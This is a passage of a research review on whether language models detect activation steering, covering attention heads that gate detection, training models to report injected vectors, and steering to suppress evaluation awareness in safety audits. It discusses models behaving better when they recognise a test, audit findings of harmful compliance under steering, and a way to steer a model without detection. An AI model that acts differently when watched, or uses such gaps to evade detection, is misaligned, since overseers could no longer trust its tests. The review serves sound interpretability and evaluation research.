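Zou and colleagues also chose favourable concepts. They screened each model's English vocabulary and kept the 300 words whose vectors the model located best, then split those words into training, validation and test sets. The accuracy figures therefore apply to these words rather than to concepts in general.

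When the researchers replaced one of the listed tokens with the concept word, without editing any activations, the models picked that word's position in only 1–11% of trials, so a visible odd word did not have the same effect as an activation edit.

### Gate heads and router heads

The answer depends on two groups of attention heads. Zou and colleagues call the first group gate heads, because their outputs affect whether the model names any position. They found these heads by training two selections, each with 32 heads from the middle layers, or about 3–4% of all the heads in each model. One selection had to suppress position reports in edited runs, and the other to produce them in unedited runs. The two selections shared about half their heads.

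Restoring the gate heads' unedited outputs on new concepts and prompts raised the share of "none" answers from 38% to 82% in Qwen, from 25% to 61% in Llama and from 24% to 81% in Gemma. Doing the same with random groups of 32 heads from the same layers had smaller effects on the validation data.

Router heads, in a later layer, help determine which position the model names. Qwen and Gemma each have two, and Llama has one. At the end of the prompt, these heads attend to the token just after the edited one. When Zou and colleagues forced them to attend to the token after a different candidate, Qwen named that candidate in 63% of trials and the edited one in 2%. Llama behaved similarly, and Gemma's figures were 36% and 28%.

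To separate the two roles, the researchers started with an unedited run and inserted outputs from edited runs into one or both groups. The table gives the share of trials in which the model named any position.

| Heads with outputs from an edited run | Qwen3-4B | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 10.6% | 37.2% | 12.2% |
| Router heads only | 14.1% | 42.7% | 9.8% |
| Gate heads only | 36.2% | 67.7% | 42.7% |
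| Both | 50.3% | 73.7% | 61.7% |

The gate heads have a much larger effect than the router heads on whether the model reports an edit. To test which heads determine the location it reports, Zou and colleagues patched in gate outputs from a run with an edit at position i and router outputs from a run with an edit at position j. The models named j in 38–40% of trials and i in only 3–5%.

The same division appears in edited runs. When the gate outputs were unedited and the router outputs were edited, the models answered "none" in 54–76% of trials, compared with 24–38% normally. A model can therefore contain information about where the edit is without reporting an edit.

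These results need not conflict with Macar and colleagues' finding that MLPs matter more than attention. Zou and colleagues' task requires moving information about the edit from one token to the end of the prompt, which only attention can do. Macar and colleagues also replaced attention outputs one layer at a time, which could miss a group of heads spread over several layers. Zou and colleagues did not study how MLPs process the signal.

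### A general detector or a selective one

A general detector of unnatural states should respond to any sufficiently large edit. Zou and colleagues tested this with random vectors of the same length as the concept vectors, in 180,000 trials per model.

| Model | Correct position | Named any position | Named any position without an edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.8% | 3.4% | 3.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.7% | 24.9% | 30.0% |
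| Gemma 3 12B | 0.0% | 4.6% | 6.7% |

Accuracy was below the 10% expected from guessing because the models mostly answered "none". The last two columns are more informative. They show that adding random vectors several times longer than the original activation did not make the models any more likely to report an edit, even though an outside test would easily flag such states.

Random edits may still leave a usable trace. When Llama named a position after a random edit, it was right about 27% of the time, compared with 10% expected by chance. So a random vector could influence which position Llama names without making it more likely to name a position at all.

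Zou and colleagues conclude that the models respond specifically to concept directions. Their comparison with random vectors exaggerates this selectivity, because they screened the concepts for success but not the random vectors. They also examined 100 concepts with low accuracy, all of which had passed a first round of screening. With digits in normal order, Qwen located these in 1.7% of trials, barely more often than it located random vectors. Deriving an edit from a word is therefore not enough to make it detectable.

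The detectable concepts differ from the others in how much their edits change the gate heads' attention scores. An attention head scores each token by multiplying a key vector from that token with a query vector from the current position. The edits changed the keys by similar amounts for both groups, with the main component only 1.08 to 1.22 times larger for the detectable concepts. But that component lined up better with the query for those concepts, so the change in the score at the relevant token was 1.8 to 5.3 times larger.

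Macar and colleagues injected concept vectors, differences between them, or directions derived from them. Their description of the carriers as covering "diverse directions" sounds more general than that. Gemma's activations have 5,376 dimensions, and 500 vectors can span at most 500 of these, or about 9%.

Even hundreds of thousands of carriers could all stay inactive when a random vector is added. Suppose a carrier becomes active when an edit adds more than 1 along its direction. A concept vector of length 10 with a cosine similarity of 0.3 to that direction adds 3. A random vector of the same length typically has a cosine of about 0.014 and adds 0.14. Among 441,000 carriers pointing in random directions, the best match would have a cosine of about 0.06, so the vector would add 0.6, which is still below the threshold.

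The selectivity is compatible with Lederman and Mahowald's content-agnostic account, because a detector could respond only to certain directions and still pass on a signal that reveals little about which direction triggered it.

The evidence favours a detector that covers many concept-like directions over one that measures how unnatural a state is. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* supports this, because Claude Opus 4.1 rarely reported random vectors but did report negated concept vectors. However, as with Claude, random vectors may instead fade before they reach a more general detector. Recording the carriers and gate heads during random injections would help decide between these explanations.

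### Using edits to study the response to edits

Both studies edit the model a second time to study how it responds to the first edit. For example, returning the gates to their values from a run without an injection combines them with components that still carry the injection. The model's answer could then partly reflect the mismatch between them, as it could with resampled components.

The controls, random groups of heads and weakly connected features, had only small effects, so general damage is an unlikely explanation. These controls do not show that the selected components work the same way in an ordinary run. Zou and colleagues' training procedure also chose heads for their effect on the answer, much as distributed alignment search chooses directions. Testing the heads on new concepts and prompts guards against overfitting, but those tests use the same kinds of edit.

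The second edit also complicates what counts as a false positive. Macar and colleagues removed the refusal direction in the control runs too, so the 7.3% of those runs in which Gemma reported an injected thought had an activation edit, though no concept injection. The trained vector at layer 29 was also present in every control run of its experiment, but Gemma never reported it.

The experiments therefore identify components that can control a report under concept injection, but they don't show what those components do in an unedited model. A natural next test would be to find unedited prompts on which the carriers are active and the gates are low, and check whether the model claims that something has changed.

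## Training a model to detect steering

Macar and colleagues raised Gemma's detection rate by 75 percentage points with a single trained vector, so the model already had much of what the task requires. Other researchers have trained the model's weights instead. Fonseca Rivera (2025) first did this with one 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model in *Training Introspective Behavior*. The revised paper, *Steering Awareness*, extends the training to seven models and adds a statistical theory of which edits a model should be able to detect.

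### A brief injection at one token

Lindsey's injections continued throughout the model's answer. In the first experiment, Fonseca Rivera added the concept vector only at the last token of the prompt, at layer 20 of 32. After that token, the model could use the edit only by attending back to it.

Before training, DeepSeek usually refused to answer the question, on the grounds that an AI language model cannot detect thoughts. It claimed to detect something in 3 of 240 edited runs and 4 of 60 unedited ones. The training data covered 40 concepts at four edit strengths. The target answer was "I detect an injected thought about" followed by the concept for edited runs, and a denial for unedited runs.

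The trained model reported 95% of injections at every strength when tested on 20 new concepts. It named the right concept in 85% of trials at the lowest strength but only 55% at the highest, where it often got stuck repeating "I detect". Detection and identification therefore responded differently to strength, as they did in Claude.

The trained model gave no false positives in 60 unedited runs, but this is weaker evidence than 60 different tests would give. The experiment counted one unedited run for each concept, although an unedited run contains no concept, so the runs are closer to repeats of a handful of prompts.

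### Training seven models

Fonseca Rivera and Africa used 500 training concepts from 21 categories, including emotions, animals, technical terms and words in other languages. They made each concept vector by subtracting the average activation for 152 everyday objects from the concept's activation. They injected each vector about two thirds of the way through the model at six strengths from 0.5 to 16, which gave 3,000 examples in which the model should report an injection.

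Another 3,000 examples taught the model what not to report. Some had no edit, some had a random noise vector of the same length as a concept vector, and some had a prompt that named the wrong concept. The researchers also added 828 multiple-choice examples, which brought the total to 6,828. They then added an equal number of ordinary instructions to preserve the model's general abilities, for a full set of 13,656 examples.

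Training used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights unchanged and learns a small correction, called an adapter, to add to them. Four passes through the data took about four hours on one A100 graphics processor. Switching off the adapter restores the original model, which serves as the untrained comparison.

The test used 121 new concepts at strengths 1, 2, 4 and 8. After training, detection rates ranged from 43.3% in Llama 3 8B to 95.5% in Qwen 2.5 32B, which named the right concept in 71.2% of trials. Before training, no model's detection rate had exceeded 8.1%. The other models were Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen 2.5 7B, QwQ 32B and a DeepSeek model. The researchers don't know why detection rates differ so much between architectures.

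Two of the figures are hard to interpret. The paper reports 88% for Llama 3 8B in another comparison, about twice the rate above. It also reports an overall rate of 90.8% for Gemma, which cannot be an average over the four test strengths. Gemma detected 56% of injections at strength 1 and 94% at strength 2, so even with perfect detection at the other two, the average would be only 87.5%. The overall rate is closer to Gemma's results at strength 4, so it may be the rate for that strength alone.

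At strength 4, Gemma's results varied little between types of concept:

| New concepts | Detected | Correctly named |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects | 95.0% | 85.0% |
| Abstract nouns | 93.3% | 78.3% |
| Verbs and adjectives | 86.7% | 68.3% |
| Specialised formats, such as SQL queries and chess notation | 93.8% | 81.3% |
| Words in 13 languages | 91.5% | 76.9% |

The test words were new, so the results show that the model did not just memorise 500 vectors. But many of the words belonged to categories the training had covered, so the results are weaker evidence about whether the model can detect vectors for behaviours, such as deception or compliance, which safety researchers are more likely to inject.

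### False positives after training

None of the seven models reported an injection in 125 unedited trials. By the rule of three, the true false-positive rate could still be about 2.4%.

In a second test, the researchers moved the injection to the first, middle or last token of the prompt. Detection rates were 88%, 93% and 84%, respectively, with false-positive rates of 4–6%. If the true false-positive rate were 4%, the chance of seeing no false positives in 125 trials would be about 0.6%. The two results therefore probably reflect different conditions, and the trained models' zero false-positive rate should not be assumed to hold in other conditions.

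If one run in a hundred were edited, only about 16% of the model's reports of an edit would be correct, given a detection rate of 93% and a false-positive rate of 5%.

Surrounding text also affected detection. When the prompt gave one concept as the topic and the researchers injected another, the detection rate was 70% at strength 2 and 84% at strength 16. In one example, a model with "dog" injected reported no anomalies after several sentences about loving cats.

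### The best test for a known direction

To explain why training works, Fonseca Rivera and Africa treat detection as a problem in statistics. Let h be the activation at the edited layer and token. They assume that, on prompts similar to x, unedited activations follow a Gaussian distribution with mean μ(x) and covariance Σ. Steering moves the mean by αv, where v is the steering vector and α its strength:

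no edit: h ~ N(μ(x), Σ)

edit: h ~ N(μ(x) + αv, Σ)

A detector that knows v and α has to decide which distribution h came from. According to the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the best test for any given false-positive rate compares how probable h is under the two distributions. The terms that are quadratic in h cancel because both distributions have the same covariance, which leaves

log [p(h | edit) / p(h | no edit)] = α vᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ(x)) − ½α² vᵀΣ⁻¹v

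Only the first term depends on h. For a positive α, the detector therefore needs just one number, called the matched-filter score:

s = vᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ(x))

Computing the score takes three steps. Subtracting μ(x) removes the part of the activation that is predictable from the prompt. Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ then gives less weight to directions in which activations normally vary a lot, and multiplying by vᵀ measures how much of the remaining difference lies along v.

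Now let δ = vᵀΣ⁻¹v. In unedited runs, s has a mean of 0 and a variance of δ. In edited runs, it has a mean of αδ and the same variance. The distance between the two means, in standard deviations, is the signal-to-noise ratio:

SNR = αδ / √δ = α√δ = α√(vᵀΣ⁻¹v)

The square root is the Mahalanobis length of v. The two equally long edits in the earlier example, one along each coordinate, therefore have SNRs of 0.3 and 3.

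If the detector reports an edit whenever s is more than k standard deviations above zero, then

false-positive rate = 1 − Φ(k)

detection rate = Φ(α√δ − k)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A false-positive rate of 1% requires k ≈ 2.33. An edit with an SNR of 3 would then be detected with a probability of Φ(0.67) ≈ 75%. In the earlier example with 5,376 dimensions, a general test of distance from the mean would detect the same edit only about 1.2% of the time. Knowing where to look makes nearly all the difference.

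The score is a weighted sum of the activation's coordinates minus a number that depends on the prompt. A transformer can approximate both, even though it isn't given v, Σ or μ(x). The theory is that fine-tuning teaches it to do so.

Identification works in a similar way. With a template v꜀ for each concept c, the best guess is the concept with the highest value of

α v꜀ᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ(x)) − ½α² v꜀ᵀΣ⁻¹v꜀

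The second term prevents long templates from winning just because they are long. But using many templates makes detection harder, because each one adds another chance of a false positive. If 500 templates gave independent scores, keeping the overall false-positive rate at 1% would require k ≈ 4.1 instead of 2.33.

### How well the formula fits Gemma

Fonseca Rivera and Africa say that Gemma's rates of 0%, 56% and 94% at strengths 0.5, 1 and 2 confirm the threshold that the formula predicts. They do not fit the formula to these rates, but the calculation is short. It has two unknowns, √δ and k, so two of the rates determine them:

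Φ(√δ − k) = 0.56, so √δ − k ≈ 0.15

Φ(2√δ − k) = 0.94, so 2√δ − k ≈ 1.55

Subtracting the first equation from the second gives √δ ≈ 1.40, and therefore k ≈ 1.25.

| Strength | Reported rate | Rate from the fitted formula |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no injection) | 0% (125 trials) | about 10% |
| 0.5 | 0% | about 29% |
| 1 | 56% | 56% (used for the fit) |
| 2 | 94% | 94% (used for the fit) |

The formula predicts that detection rises with strength, but the real curve is much steeper at the low end. A stricter threshold doesn't fix this mismatch. If the false-positive rate is 2.4%, the highest value compatible with the 125 trials, and the formula is fitted to the 56% detection rate at strength 1, it predicts about 18% at strength 0.5 and 99% at strength 2. Both predictions are too high.

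Lack of practice can't explain the 0% at strength 0.5 either, since the training data included injections at that strength.

One possible explanation is that δ varies between concepts, whereas the fit uses a single value. With a very strict threshold, each concept would go from almost never detected to almost always detected at its own strength. If about half of these strengths lay between 0.5 and 1, and most of the rest between 1 and 2, the average would follow the reported rates. Three averages cannot test this explanation, because enough different strengths could produce almost any smooth curve. Detection rates for individual concepts at closely spaced strengths would test it.

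The jump in Gemma's detection rate is compatible with a matched filter, but it doesn't favor one over the many other detectors that also have a threshold, including the simple neurons described earlier.

### Transfer to other kinds of vector

A matched filter should also respond to vectors that point in roughly the same direction as its template. Let c be the cosine similarity between an injected vector and the template after rescaling each direction by its natural variation. The filter's SNR for that vector is c times its SNR for a perfectly aligned vector of the same rescaled length. If the perfectly aligned vector has an SNR of 4 and the false-positive rate is 1%, the detection rate is 95% at c = 1, 37% at c = 0.5 and 1% at c = 0.

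To test this, Fonseca Rivera and Africa made steering vectors in ten ways and gave them all the same length. The training vectors came from contrastive activation addition (CAA), the difference of averages described earlier. The other methods included taking the weights of classifiers that separate concept activations from baseline ones, and using statistics to find directions with special patterns of variation.

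Detection rates had a correlation above 0.9 with cosine similarity to the CAA vector. The model detected at least 67% of vectors from methods that gave similar directions, such as logistic regression and support vector machines, though ridge regression was slightly lower, at 64%. It detected about 0% of vectors from principal component analysis (PCA) and independent component analysis (ICA), which were almost perpendicular to the CAA vectors.

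These methods fall mainly into two groups, one with similar directions and high detection, the other with neither. Two clusters can produce a high correlation even if detection does not rise smoothly between them, so the result supports the general idea more than the exact formula. The paper also reports cosine similarity without rescaling for natural variation.

The failure on PCA vectors could have a second cause. PCA finds the direction in which a set of activations varies most. If activations on ordinary prompts also vary widely in that direction, Σ⁻¹ gives it little weight, and even a filter designed for that vector would have a weak signal. For vectors of equal length, 100 times as much variance along the vector's direction means one tenth the SNR. The model may therefore miss a PCA vector because its direction is unfamiliar, because it resembles natural variation, or for both reasons.

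The researchers point out that someone could exploit this gap to steer a trained model without being detected. The attacker would need a direction that the detector misses but still changes the model's behaviour as intended. Low detection alone is not enough, because a vector with no effect on the later layers would also go unreported.

### Directional or generic detection

The results on PCA, ICA and random noise suggest that the trained models do not simply report any sufficiently unusual state. Fonseca Rivera and Africa tested each model on 50 noise vectors of the same length as concept vectors. The models generally did not report them, although such noise would probably score as more extreme than a concept vector on an outside test.

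But during training, the researchers also rewarded the model for answering "no" when they added random noise, so its rejection of more noise is a learned skill. This is almost no evidence about whether an untrained model has a generic anomaly detector. If the model had one before training, the training would have taught it to ignore the detector's signal unless the edit also looked like a concept.

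The PCA and ICA results are better evidence of a directional detector, since these vectors are not listed among the training examples. They are not conclusive either, because a model that learns to ignore large random shifts may also ignore shifts in other unfamiliar directions.

A cleaner experiment would train one copy of the model with noise among the negative examples and another without it, then test both on noise and on PCA vectors. If the second copy flagged noise as steering, the detector's narrowness would come from the training data. Fonseca Rivera's first DeepSeek model would be a good starting point, because its negative examples were all unedited runs.

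Results from models trained to detect steering can't establish how untrained models respond to it. Claude Opus 4.1 and Zou and colleagues' three models responded weakly to random vectors, which also suggests directional detection, and neither experiment involved training a model to reject noise.

### How different concepts lead to the same report

A trained model has to turn hundreds of different concept vectors into one answer, "I detect". Fonseca Rivera and Africa studied how Gemma does this by comparing edited and unedited runs at each layer. At layer 28, where the concept vector is injected, the difference between the runs is the vector itself. Over the following layers, the differences for 18 new concepts all turned steadily towards a shared detection direction.

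To describe the change, they fitted a formula that predicts the difference at layer 41, the last layer, from the injected vector:

Δ₄₁ ≈ Av + b

Here A is a matrix and b is a vector that is the same for every concept. They fitted both on 140 training concepts and tested them on others. The predicted and actual differences had a cosine similarity of 0.85. A version that only rescaled v reached 0.44, and one that used only b reached 0.31.

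They call the process a distributed rotation, but the term is loose. A true rotation preserves the angle between any two vectors, so it could not make the vectors for different concepts point in more similar directions. Adding the same vector to both can do this. For example, (1, 0) and (0, 1) are perpendicular, but adding (2, 2) to each gives (3, 2) and (2, 3), which have a cosine similarity of 0.92. The matrix A could have a similar effect by shrinking vectors along the directions in which concepts differ.

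The 0.31 figure is also puzzling, because the paper gives a cosine similarity of 0.75 between the differences and their mean direction. The best single prediction for all concepts should be close to that mean, so a formula that uses only b should also score about 0.75.

To test causation, the researchers computed the predicted vector Av + b for a concept and added it at layer 41 of the fine-tuned model, which triggered a report. The untrained model transforms injected vectors about as predictably, with a cosine similarity in this comparison of 0.79, against 0.83 for the fine-tuned model. But adding the untrained model's prediction to the fine-tuned model did not trigger a report. They conclude that training redirected an existing pathway instead of building a new one.

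The test shows that the direction at the end of the pathway can cause the report, but reveals little about how the model produces that direction. A vector added at the last layer affects the token scores almost directly. For "anger", the predicted vector adds 95.8 to the score for "Yes" and subtracts 155.9 from the score for "No", while the original concept vector changes them by only −1.7 and 0. Such a vector might make the model answer "Yes" to any question. Adding it while asking factual questions whose correct answer is "no" would show whether its effect is specific to questions about injections.

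Tests on the layers in between suggest that many components contribute. The logit lens showed that the injection at first weakened the signal for a detection report, which recovered and exceeded its unedited level by layer 34. The researchers also restored attention outputs to their unedited values across different ranges of layers:

| Attention outputs restored | Detection score for "anger" | "Fear" | "Love" |
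|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.723 | 0.498 | 0.520 |
| Layers 29–30 | 0.535 | 0.535 | 0.387 |
| Layers 29–37 | 0.482 | 0.434 | 0.332 |
| Layers 29–41 | 0.393 | 0.393 | 0.332 |
| None, in an unedited run | 0.348 | 0.348 | 0.348 |

Restoring more layers brought the scores closer to the unedited level, although restoring the first two raised the score for "fear". Detection returned to its unedited level when attention in layers 29 and 30 could respond to the edit but the edit could not spread further, so this early response was not enough for detection by itself.

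Ablating the five most important attention heads in any one layer changed detection by less than 3%. This does not rule out a larger group spread across layers, like the 32 gate heads that Zou and colleagues found in untrained models. Self-repair could also hide the importance of a few heads.

Detection also depends on the depth of the injection. Gemma's detection rate was 88% for injections halfway through the model, 91% at the usual depth and 87% at layer 35, but only 12% a quarter of the way through. According to the paper, this is because the model has not yet formed the meaning of a concept at such an early layer.

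### What detection training costs

The adapter changes layers that the model also uses for ordinary tasks. Fonseca Rivera and Africa measured general ability with MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They found a trade-off between detection and capability, even though the training data included ordinary instructions. Scaling down the adapter's contribution reduces the loss of capability.

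The detection-trained model also complied with more harmful requests. The researchers tested Qwen 2.5 32B without steering on 100 requests from AdvBench, a set of plainly harmful requests such as writing software to exploit a security flaw. The original model complied with 1% and the detection-trained model with 23%. Other researchers have found that even light fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's refusals, so the cause may be fine-tuning in general rather than training on detection. Testing a copy trained for just as long on only ordinary instructions would help separate the two explanations.

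This limits what a trained detector can show about the original model. *Avoiding steering awareness by optimizing steering* argues that the fine-tuned model is no longer the model under evaluation, so its safe behaviour would not guarantee that the original is safe. The AdvBench results show that this is a practical concern. The trained model's detection rate is also poor evidence of how often the original detects an edit, though it does show that the activations contain enough information for the model to detect edits after a small change to its weights.

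### Detection did not bring resistance

A model that recognises an injected thought might discount it. To test this, Fonseca Rivera and Africa took 150 factual questions from the PopQA dataset and paired each correct answer with a plausible wrong one. They then steered the model towards the wrong answer and counted how often it gave it.

Steering succeeded more often in every model trained to detect it than in that model's untrained version, by 4 to 25 percentage points. These overall results contrast with an illustration in the paper that shows a trained model resisting a push towards the wrong capital of France.

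The gap could exist even if training didn't make the models more suggestible, because some of the untrained models became incoherent under steering, and nonsense doesn't count as the targeted wrong answer. Suppose an untrained model gives the wrong answer in 40 of 100 trials and nonsense in 30. Steering succeeds in 40% of trials, but 57% of the model's coherent answers are wrong. A trained model that gives the wrong answer in 55 trials and never produces nonsense would seem 15 points more susceptible, even though a slightly smaller share of its coherent answers is wrong. Comparing the models at steering strengths that leave both coherent would be fairer.

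The researchers also made separate steering vectors for the two versions of each model, using each version's own activations, and matched the vectors in length. This avoids testing the trained model with a vector made for different weights, but two vectors of equal length may still differ in how strongly they affect the model.

They repeated the test on AdvBench, this time with a vector that pushed Qwen 2.5 32B towards complying with harmful requests:

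| Steering strength | Original model complies | Detection-trained model complies |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 23% |
| 4 | 2% | 34% |
| 8 | 4% | 37% |
| 16 | 13% | 49% |
| 32 | 19% | 55% |

The trained model was less safe at every strength, but whether steering affected it more depends on the scale. From no steering to strength 32, compliance rose by 32 percentage points in the trained model and 18 in the original. In log-odds, it rose by about 1.4 in the trained model and about 3.1 in the original. The 3.1 is imprecise because the original model's starting rate of 1% is a single request out of 100. Most of the difference at the lower strengths existed before any steering, so the table is better evidence that training damaged the model's refusals than that it made the model more sensitive to steering.

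The two tests show that detecting an injection is not enough to make the model resist it, though they don't show that detection itself harms resistance. This is unsurprising, because the loss rewarded correct answers to questions about injections, and no training example asked the model to answer a factual question correctly while a vector pushed it towards the wrong answer. The model could therefore learn to say "I detect" when its activations had been edited without learning to remove the edit's effect on anything else.

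The tests also don't show whether the trained model detected the edits during these tasks. It may not have, because a question about a capital city doesn't prompt it to look for an injection the way the detection question does, and the vectors for wrong answers and harmful compliance differ from the single-concept vectors used in training. Asking the model about injections immediately after it answers, with the steering still in place, would show whether it failed to detect the edit or detected it but still gave the steered answer.

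Fonseca Rivera and Africa suggest explicitly training models to give correct answers despite an edit, though they do not know whether this would compete with detection for the same layers. McKenzie (2026) found that fine-tuning on synthetic examples of self-correction strengthened a model's recovery from steering. However, steering a model during training can change the habits it learns, and Fonseca Rivera and Africa found it hard to keep models fluent when training them to reject steering. Fonseca Rivera and Africa still do not expect the gap between detection and resistance to persist in a sufficiently advanced model.

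## Steering in tests of evaluation-aware models

Developers run safety tests to learn how a model will behave in ordinary use, but a model that recognises a test may behave better during it than elsewhere. In the system card for Claude Sonnet 5, its June 2026 report on tests of the model, Anthropic said that Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier models did, but that the effects on its behaviour had so far been modest.

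Some researchers try to remove this evaluation awareness by steering the model's activations during the test. That works only if the edit doesn't become a new cue. If testers edit activations and ordinary users never do, a model that notices an edit has good evidence that it is being tested.

### A model trained to behave differently in tests

In *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act Like They Are Deployed*, Hua and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write type hints in Python code when it believes it is being tested. Type hints are optional labels for the kind of data a variable holds. They are harmless and easy to count, so they show whether the model is acting as if tested or deployed. The researchers then steered the model to act as if deployed, using a vector from the model as it was before this training.

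The trained model's activations on test prompts may contain both a belief, "this is a test", and a plan, "write type hints". A vector computed from these activations could contain both, so subtracting it might remove the type hints directly while leaving the belief intact. The earlier model had not been trained to associate tests with type hints, so a vector computed from its activations should contain much less of the plan. The method requires the direction for evaluation awareness to still represent roughly the same thing after the later training.

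### Steering results in system cards

Anthropic has used similar edits on its own models, partly with prompts from Hua and colleagues. Its researchers subtract a vector or SAE feature related to evaluation awareness, then measure how often the model mentions a test and how often it misbehaves. Most of the evidence comes from automated audits, in which another model sets up scenarios and scores the responses.

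The first results appeared in Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*. For Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic subtracted vectors at the middle layer that were 0.25 times as long as an average activation. For Claude Opus 4.6 and an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic used a strength of 0.1 at every layer. The total edit can still be larger at this lower strength, because the additions accumulate in the residual stream. Ten vectors of length 0.1 that pointed the same way would add up to the length of an average activation.

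| Model | Misaligned behaviour in the audits | Control edits |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Rose with several of the edits | The strongest effects clearly exceeded those of random SAE features |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Rose modestly | Random SAE features had similar but weaker effects |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Rose moderately with one of four vectors | Vectors from neutral sentences had much smaller effects |
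| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | Rose moderately with all three vectors | Vectors from neutral sentences had modest or nonsignificant effects |

Anthropic attributed part of the rise in Opus 4.5 to steering pushing the model out of distribution, regardless of what the vector represented. On separate tests of deception and sycophancy, random features sometimes changed the scores as much as the evaluation-awareness vectors did. Without the controls, the researchers might have attributed the whole change to evaluation awareness.

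For the two later models, the control vectors came from sentence pairs such as "The train arrived at the station" and "The train left the station". These vectors are differences between natural activations, so they should be a fairer comparison than random noise. But they could still disturb the later layers less than an evaluation-awareness vector of the same length.

The edits mostly made the models more willing to help with misuse or follow harmful system prompts. In Opus 4.6, rates of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime stayed near zero. Its scores on biology questions didn't change, so there was no sign that the model was deliberately underperforming.

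It is hard to tell whether the models became more compliant because they no longer suspected a test. One feature that Anthropic suppressed in Sonnet 4.5 represents "fake or suspicious content", and a model may need that kind of suspicion to recognise real misuse. In one audit with this feature suppressed, Sonnet trained a system on user data marked "DO NOT USE" while writing that this violated the policy. Anthropic suggests that Opus 4.6 may similarly recognise misuse partly by considering whether it is being tested, which would also help in real use.

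Results from other models also suggest that the vectors encode more than evaluation awareness. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* tests four of the Claude steering strategies on Kimi-K2.5, an open-weight model. Only the contrast between fictional and real scenarios transferred, and it changed harmfulness along with awareness. A new vector could raise or lower awareness but reduced harm at every strength. In *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models*, steering test awareness changed safety behaviour, but the size and direction of the change depended on the model. Testers therefore can't assume that reducing awareness always reveals more harm.

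Anthropic also examined 1,000 responses that an earlier version of Sonnet 4.5 generated without activation edits. Among those that did not mention a test, the activity of four features related to evaluation awareness predicted which were misaligned, weakly but better than chance. This correlation doesn't prove that awareness improved the model's behaviour, but steering cannot have produced it.

### Models that correct themselves while steered

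A steered model sometimes returns to the original task partway through an answer. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, call this endogenous steering resistance. They gave five Llama and Gemma models 38 requests for explanations while adding an unrelated SAE feature at every generated token. For each feature, they set the strength so that first attempts averaged about 30 out of 100.

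In one case, researchers steered Llama 3.3 70B towards body positions and asked it how to calculate a probability. It wrote about standing, sitting and lying down, then said "Wait, I made a mistake!" and started again. A judge model scored the first attempt 0 and the second 75.

Llama 3.3 70B restarted in 7.4% of 4,877 steered answers, and its last attempt was better than its first in 3.8% of all answers. The four smaller models improved after a restart in less than 1% of answers. None of the models restarted in 7,892 runs without steering. The effect does not depend on SAE features, since vectors made from Wikipedia articles gave a rate of 3.6%.

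The visible text is enough to cause the restarts, even without the edit. McKenzie and colleagues copied the beginnings of off-topic answers into unsteered runs and let the model continue. It restarted in 7.0–13.5% of these runs, compared with 2–3% of matched steered runs. About 95% of its corrections succeeded in the unsteered runs, compared with about half in the steered runs, so the steering that caused the off-topic answers also made them harder to correct.

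What happens after the restart is less clear, because the steering continues. The researchers compared three kinds of steered text from 447 successful recoveries, using a separate relevance score:

| Steered text | Relevance score |
|---|---|
| Answer with no prefix | 8.7 |
| Continuation of an on-topic prefix written without steering | 30.4 |
| Model's own text after correcting itself | 54.5 |

On-topic text accounts for roughly half of the improvement. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that the correction may provide better context than an ordinary prefix or activate internal mechanisms that resist the steering. But selection could also explain part of the gap, because the third group includes only recoveries that had already succeeded, whereas the second includes continuations that failed. To test this, the researchers could stop each answer just after the restart, generate new continuations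 under steering, and score all of them.

The activity of 26 SAE features differed between matched and mismatched pairs of questions and answers. Removing these features lowered the rate of successful recovery from 3.8% to 2.8%. When random features with similar activity were removed instead, the rate was 4.2%, which was within the margin of error of the original rate. About half of the 26 features responded more to on-topic text, and removing either half reduced recovery. The features therefore contribute to self-correction but don't form a simple detector of off-topic text.

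The 3.8% recovery rate may not apply to evaluation awareness. McKenzie and colleagues excluded the more abstract labelled features because models struggle to recognise such steering as abnormal. A model steered away from evaluation awareness may also produce no visibly wrong text to correct. However, it could reread a contrived prompt and again conclude that it is being tested. Instructions to monitor itself could make this more likely. Telling Llama to stop if it noticed itself going off-topic raised successful recovery to 14.8%. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* found that removing instructions about the model's own thinking from system prompts eliminated evaluation awareness.

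### From a detectable edit to a change in behaviour

For steering to spoil a test by alerting the model, the edit must be detectable, the model must detect it and infer from the edit that it is being tested, and that inference must change the model's behaviour. The evidence is much weaker for the later steps.

An outside tester should usually be able to detect these edits. Suppose activations have 5,000 coordinates, a mean of zero and a typical length of 100. The standard deviation along an average direction is then 100/√5,000 ≈ 1.4. A shift of 25, the strength used on Opus 4.5, is about 18 standard deviations. If the variance along the steering direction is 100 times the average, the shift is still about 1.8 standard deviations at each token, and a tester can combine evidence from many tokens.

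Subtraction can also make a state look more ordinary. If a coordinate for evaluation awareness is usually near 0 in conversations and near 25 in tests, subtracting 25 during a test returns it to its usual range for conversations. The coordinate would no longer look unusual by itself, so a reader would have to notice that it doesn't fit the text, which still looks like a test.

It is unknown whether a model detects an edit that suppresses the concept of being tested. Some models report concept injections, and training can make these reports much more common. Claude Opus 4.1 also reported negated concept vectors, but the conversation hadn't raised the concepts they pushed away from, whereas a model in a test may already represent the concept that the edit removes. The steering experiments on Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview measured evaluation awareness and behaviour, not whether the model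 noticed the edit.

There is no direct evidence that a model takes steering as a sign that it is being tested. If any noticeable edit suggested a test, the control vectors in Opus 4.6 should have made it mention tests much more often. They changed how often it mentioned tests far less than the main vector did, and the main vector made mentions less frequent. This is weak evidence that steering does not suggest a test, because the model may not have detected the control vectors, or may have suspected a test without mentioning it.

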